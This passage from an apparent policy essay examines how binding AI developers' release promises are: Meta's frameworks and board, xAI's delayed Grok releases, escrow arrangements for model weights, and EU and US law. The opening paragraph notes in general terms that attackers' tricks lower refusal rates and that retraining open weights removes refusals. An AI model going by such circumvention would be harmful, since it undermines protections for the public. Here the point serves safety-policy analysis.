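The figures for biology are less reassuring. Meta says a model above the moderate level would have to refuse, or answer safely, at least 80 per cent of the requests in one test of dangerous questions. The minimum falls to 40 per cent when attackers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards, so a model could still meet it while giving unsafe answers to as many as six requests in ten. Refusals also offer little protection once people can retrain the model. Meta says it will take this into account for open releases, and will train the model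 in the dangerous field to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

### When keeping a promise proves little

If a developer says its flagship model is too dangerous to publish and sells access to it instead, the decision both keeps its safety promise and protects its revenue, so outsiders learn very little about its motives.

Suppose half of all developers would always withhold a dangerous model, and the other half only say they would. If withholding it is also more profitable, the insincere developers might withhold it nine times in ten. The chance that a developer that withholds its model is sincere would then be about 53 per cent (1 ÷ 1.9), barely above the initial 50 per cent.

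Now suppose rivals are publishing similar models, so a developer that withholds its model loses users. The insincere developers might then withhold theirs only one time in ten, which would raise the chance that a developer that withholds its model is sincere to about 91 per cent (1 ÷ 1.1). These figures are invented, but keeping a promise is better evidence of sincerity when the developer loses more by keeping it.

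Few developers have faced that test. Z.AI made a modest sacrifice by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while other Chinese companies were publishing strong models. Moonshot accepted a lower cybersecurity score so that it could publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, and neither company gave up a release altogether.

### Promising to keep publishing

Revenue helps a developer keep a promise to withhold dangerous models, but it also tempts the developer to break a promise to keep publishing. That temptation returns with every new model and usually grows as the models improve.

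In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In the 2026 version, it replaced this sentence with a mention of sharing weights when that is consistent with the framework. Strictly speaking, Meta broke no promise, because it had only stated an intention.

Meta's later statements were also easy to satisfy. Two days before Muse Spark's launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release open versions of its new models at some point. Meta wanted to keep some parts proprietary and check that the releases would not create new safety risks. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights on 5 August and promised to open it five days later.

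In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) pointed out that Zuckerberg had promised only "some" open models and Wang only "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2, which left both room to hold something back. Patience also argued that businesses would find it hard to plan around a supplier that had changed its licensing policy twice in six months.

If a promise has no date, it can also be impossible to say when it was broken. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 and has never released it, but there was no day on which it clearly broke its word. Mistral's promise to open its future models is easier to check, because a single closed model would break it. Mistral would then also lose the trust of customers who chose it to avoid depending on a closed supplier.

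Users have the firmest protection against losing access to a model when the developer has already published it under an irrevocable licence. People who downloaded Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 can keep using it even if Meta never publishes another model. But Meta cannot withdraw their permission if it discovers that the model is dangerous, and the licence does not oblige Meta to provide safety updates.

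Google's early Gemma terms had the opposite weakness. They let Google restrict people's use of a model, which might help it respond to a dangerous fault, but users had to trust the company not to use that power for other reasons. A licence that lets the developer correct its mistakes cannot also give users complete security.

### Publishing later: xAI's Grok models

Elon Musk's company xAI has repeatedly promised to publish its older models. In March 2024, Musk said it would open Grok within the week, and on 17 March it published Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The 318-gigabyte download contained 314 billion weights (Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*). xAI released a base model that it had not fine-tuned for any particular task, rather than the chatbot customers were using.

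When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said its general policy was to publish the previous model once the new one was mature. He expected to release Grok 2 within a few months, but the weights came out six months later, on 23 August, when the model was about a year old. Jiang reported in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that Musk presented Grok 2 as the company's best model of the previous year.

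The terms were also much stricter than those for Grok-1. Research and non-commercial use were free, but businesses had to follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody could use the model to train other large AI models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Musk had promised to open the model but had not said under what licence.

Musk also said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which meant around late February 2026. On 8 February, he answered "Yes" when someone on X asked whether xAI would open it, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). It is unclear whether xAI has published the weights since.

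Promises like these are easy to keep, because the company has a better model to sell by the time it publishes the old one. Breaking them may also do the company little harm, since few developers will be waiting to build on a year-old model. Moonshot and Mistral made more demanding promises. They set publication dates only a few weeks after their models went on sale, so customers could quickly see whether the companies had met them.

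Publishing later also gives a developer time to discover that a model is dangerous and keep it closed, which is the option value discussed earlier. But Musk's promise included no safety exception, so if the model had proved dangerous, xAI would have had to either break the promise or publish the model anyway. A better promise would set a release date, specify which test results would cancel the release, and name someone other than the developer to judge those results.

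### Testing before publishing

Testing a model costs much less than training it, so a promise to test is fairly easy to keep. Delaying or cancelling a release because of bad results is more expensive, so a promise to do that is harder to keep. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more testing, and when it released the weights, it also published its study of what attackers could do with the model.

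Meta gave outsiders less to examine when it released Muse Spark Open. That day, it announced that the model had met the thresholds its framework required. It put its detailed results in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, and said a full evaluation report would follow soon.

Meta's 2026 framework allowed this. It requires Meta to update its safety report "promptly" when it opens a model that it previously only hosted, but not to publish the update before the release. A late report matters less for a hosted model, because the company can still act on criticism. If outside experts found a serious mistake in the report on Muse Spark Open, Meta could no longer recall the weights.

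Outsiders notice when companies fail to publish safety documents. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for a finished safety framework, which it published that August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. Both companies suffered some embarrassment but no penalty.

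### Meta's board and who controls it

In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He said Meta was giving its "independent board of directors" the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models, and that the board would review whether each release met them. He encouraged other companies to do the same and suggested a similar process for the whole industry.

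On paper, this is a considerable change from April, when the framework left the decision to Wang or his risk director and gave the board only general oversight of compliance. Patience called it a meaningful concession from a founder-controlled company.

But Zuckerberg largely controls the board too. He chairs it, and Meta's shareholders elect the directors every year. His special shares, which have ten votes each, give him about 60 per cent of the votes. Directors who are independent in the usual sense of not working for Meta still need his support to keep their seats. If they blocked a release he wanted, he could replace them at the next election.

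Zuckerberg also did not specify in the essay whether the board would review models before release, could block them, or would publish its decisions. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026), a former Meta vice president for civil rights, questioned whether the essay matched Meta's record.

Muse Spark Open gave Meta an early chance to show how the arrangement worked. When Meta announced the model in October, it referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a different name from the one it had used in April. The board may have approved this version, but the announcement did not mention the board, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the directors had reviewed the model, what evidence they had seen or whether any had objected.

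Meta has set up a more independent body before. Its Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, gets its money through a separate trust and publishes its decisions. Meta has agreed to follow those rulings, but not the board's wider policy recommendations, and Meta chose the first co-chairs. The public can still compare the board's decisions with what Meta does.

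OpenAI has gone further by involving public officials. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the company included this power in its October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If OpenAI ignored the committee, it would risk a dispute with officials it does not appoint.

### Ways to bind a developer

Developers could make their promises stronger by giving up some control in advance, but it is hard to do this without also giving up the power to stop a dangerous release.

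One method is to set an automatic opening date, as the Business Source License does for software by granting users wider rights from a fixed date. This works because people already have the code. If a developer published a model's weights under such a licence, the date would change what people could legally do with them, but criminals could misuse the model from the first day, so the licence could not stop a dangerous release.

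If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, an opening date is just another promise. The developer can still refuse to publish a dangerous model, but it can also refuse for commercial reasons.

A third party could hold the weights and publish them on the agreed date. Software customers have long used a similar arrangement, called escrow, in which an independent agent keeps a copy of a program's source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

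The KDE Free Qt Foundation shows how this can protect a whole community. KDE, a free desktop for Linux, depends on Qt, a programming toolkit that originally belonged to the company Trolltech. In 1998 KDE and Trolltech created a foundation that could release Qt under a very permissive licence if the company stopped publishing free versions. Under later agreements, the foundation can do so if 12 months pass without a new free release. The arrangement has survived several changes in Qt's ownership.

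The foundation mainly needed legal rights, because the public already had Qt's code. An organisation holding a closed AI model would need to obtain the weights, protect them from theft and confirm that the developer had supplied the right files. The developer could help by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the files, when it launched the hosted model. If the weights were later published, anyone could calculate their hash and check that it matched.

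This check would also make it harder to improve a model's safety before release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which changed the weights, so they would not have matched a hash of the version Meta had been selling. An escrow agreement would need to allow such changes and require an independent party to confirm that they were made for safety.

An escrow agreement can include an exception that lets someone stop a dangerous release. The holder could wait for test results and refuse to publish if they were bad enough. The holder or an independent panel would have to make that decision, because a developer deciding alone could use the exception to protect its sales. An agreement with no exception would be the strongest but most dangerous promise to publish.

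Company charters bind developers more loosely. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders, not customers, can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the company. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent.

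A charter like this lets the directors stop a dangerous release, but it also lets them close a harmless model if they can explain how that serves the company's purpose. *Musk v. OpenAI* ended because Musk had sued too late, so it did not settle whether a founding promise of openness is enforceable.

Outside audits mainly raise the chance that somebody notices a broken promise. An audit can help stop a dangerous release only if the auditor finishes before the weights are public and somebody has the power to act on the findings. Auditors who depend on a developer's fees may also be reluctant to report bad news. Accountants who audit companies have the same conflict of interest, and the United States created a regulator for them in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed.

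### What the law enforces

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, publish its weights, and describe its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

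The most capable models do not qualify for this relief, even if they are open. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

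The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work well for a hosted model but not for weights people have already downloaded, so the duties that apply before release matter more for open models.

The EU imposes these duties regardless of what the developer has promised. The accompanying code of practice comes closer to enforcing a developer's own promises, because companies that sign it commit to writing a safety framework and following it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025.

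California's SB 53 holds developers to their published commitments more directly. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are doing so. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

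If Meta's models exceed the computing limit, SB 53 turns parts of its framework from a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But Meta still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a threshold, publish a model's weights and explain the change afterwards. The maximum penalty is also tiny for Meta, which by August had raised its minimum planned investment for 2026 to $130 billion, according to Patience. SB 53 does not require a developer to keep a promise to publish future models.

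Consumer law can sometimes punish broken promises too. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of violating an earlier order about its privacy practices. But Facebook was already bound by that order, and the case concerned how it was treating people's data at the time. It would be harder to show that a developer deceived anyone if it sincerely planned to publish its next model and later changed its mind.

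The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Under an accord signed in September 2026, six companies, including Meta and OpenAI, agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The accord could make broken promises easier to detect, but it gives no one a legal right to enforce them.

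Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. This liability would give a developer a financial reason to be careful even if it had made no safety promises.

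Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, this is the most useful stage to intervene, because the government could still prevent the release. The developer's promise to withhold dangerous models would then matter less, since the government would make the final decision. But the government could not make a company publish a safe model that it would rather sell.
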